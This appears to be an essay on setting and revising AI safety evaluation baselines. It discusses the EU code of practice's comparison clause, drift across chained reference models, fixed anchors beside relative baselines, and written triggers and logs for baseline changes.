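The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, has a clause on "similarly safe or safer" models, which a provider can use, for example, to avoid bringing in independent external evaluators. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios from those of a safe reference model, and its scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher. The provider must also allow for uncertainty in the comparison.

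The code limits which models can serve as the reference. The model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out. Either way, there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Requiring the full assessment makes sense because it ties the comparison to an absolute judgement. The exception for older models is weaker, since a model could have been on the market for a year without anyone testing it to the code's standard.

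Drift can still occur if a model that qualified through a comparison later becomes the reference for another. Each margin may be negligible, but together they can add up to a significant difference. Regulators could prevent this by requiring every new model in the chain to match the first one that went through the full assessment.

### Why relative baselines need a fixed one beside them

One good reason to use a relative baseline is that errors in the test affect both sides of the comparison and partly cancel out. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's automated grader to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. Suppose it catches every violation and also flags 2% of safe responses. A system with a true violation rate of 2% then scores 3.96%, and a reference with a true rate of 0.8% scores 2.78%. The true ratio is 2.5, which is graded Fair, but the measured ratio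 is 1.4, which is graded Good. If the false alarms affected only the system's score, the ratio would be almost 5 and the grade would be Poor.

Relative baselines also use evidence from real-world use, which a laboratory test can't supply. If millions of people have used a model for a year without serious harm, a new model that does harmful things no more often than the old one on a good test is probably fairly safe too. An absolute threshold requires someone to say how many completed test tasks correspond to a real danger, and the evidence for such figures is usually poor.

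Supporters also argue that a developer should be responsible only for the harm it adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may protect nobody. This argument is strongest when the two models are equally cheap, easy to use and hard to monitor. It is weaker when the existing model needs expensive hardware or refuses most dangerous requests, because a new model without those limits could bring the same capability to many more people.

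All of these arguments depend on the reference being acceptable, and a comparison can't establish that. A year without a known disaster may mean the model is safe, or that attackers haven't yet learned to use it. The argument about added harm also assumes that one company's release has no effect on what its competitors do next. If each release makes the next one easier to justify, the harm a company adds includes some of the harm from later releases.

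Adding a fixed anchor to the relative baseline limits drift and keeps most of the relative baseline's advantages. For example, a developer could require every model's violation rate to be no more than 10% above its predecessor's and no more than 25% above that of a fixed earlier model. If the fixed model's rate is 10%, the next two releases could reach 11% and 12.1%. A third at 13.3% would pass the first test but fail the second, which has a limit of 12.5%. The risk threshold would still apply to all three, since a model can pass both comparisons and be too dangerous to release.

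The anchor should be a model that testers rerun on each new version of the test, because an old score alone becomes less comparable whenever the test changes. OpenAI's 2021 tools have a related problem as a baseline, because fewer people each year remember how hard a task was with only those tools. Preserving the results of people who attempted the tasks without AI would help.

### A procedure for changing a baseline

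The evaluator should write the triggers down before seeing the results. A reasonable set for a yearly safety evaluation would be:

1. Correct any error that changes a published conclusion, or that changes the rate for any type of harm by more than 5% of its value when testers regrade stored responses.
2. Restate or splice the series if bridging runs show that a new suite or harness changes any result by more than 1 point and by more than two standard errors.
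3. Start a new expected trend only after the chosen persistence test has signalled, someone has identified the cause, and at least eight later results fit the new trend. Until then, call it provisional.
4. Begin work on a harder test once the best model passes 80% of the current one.

Setting the figures in advance matters more than their exact values, though an evaluator with small test suites will need larger margins than these. The triggers should apply whether a revision makes the latest system look better or worse. A yearly review of the baseline is also worthwhile even if no trigger has been met, because slow drift may never meet one.

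An outside evaluator, or a safety group that doesn't report to the team whose system is being tested, should decide whether to revise the baseline. A team that has just had a bad result has a reason to want a new baseline. The team should still give evidence, because it knows things that nobody else does, such as when it changed a filter. The NHS guide rightly tells analysts to talk to the people who made the changes. An outside auditor can check the decision against the written triggers, as verifiers do for greenhouse gas reports.

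Evaluators should run the old and new versions of a test side by side before retiring the old one. For a yearly evaluation, a sensible minimum would be to run both versions on two releases from each of several developers. Evaluators should first test models that vendors are about to withdraw, even if the new version of the test is still a draft.

The evaluator should then publish both series, with the original figures clearly labelled, and record the change in a dated log. For the change of grader described earlier, an entry could look like this:

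| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 March 2027 |
| Change | Grader 2 replaces grader 1 |
| Trigger | Regrading changed last year's rate by a quarter |
| Bridging results | Last year's responses: 12% → 9%; this year's: 15% → 10% |
| Reference baseline | Restated from 12% to 9%; original figure still published |
| Expected trend | Refitted to the regraded results |
| Risk threshold | Same level of risk; 20% with grader 1 becomes 13% with grader 2 |
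| Decision | Made by the outside evaluator; the tested team's objections attached |

The bridging results put the converted threshold somewhere between 13% and 15%, and the entry uses the lower figure.
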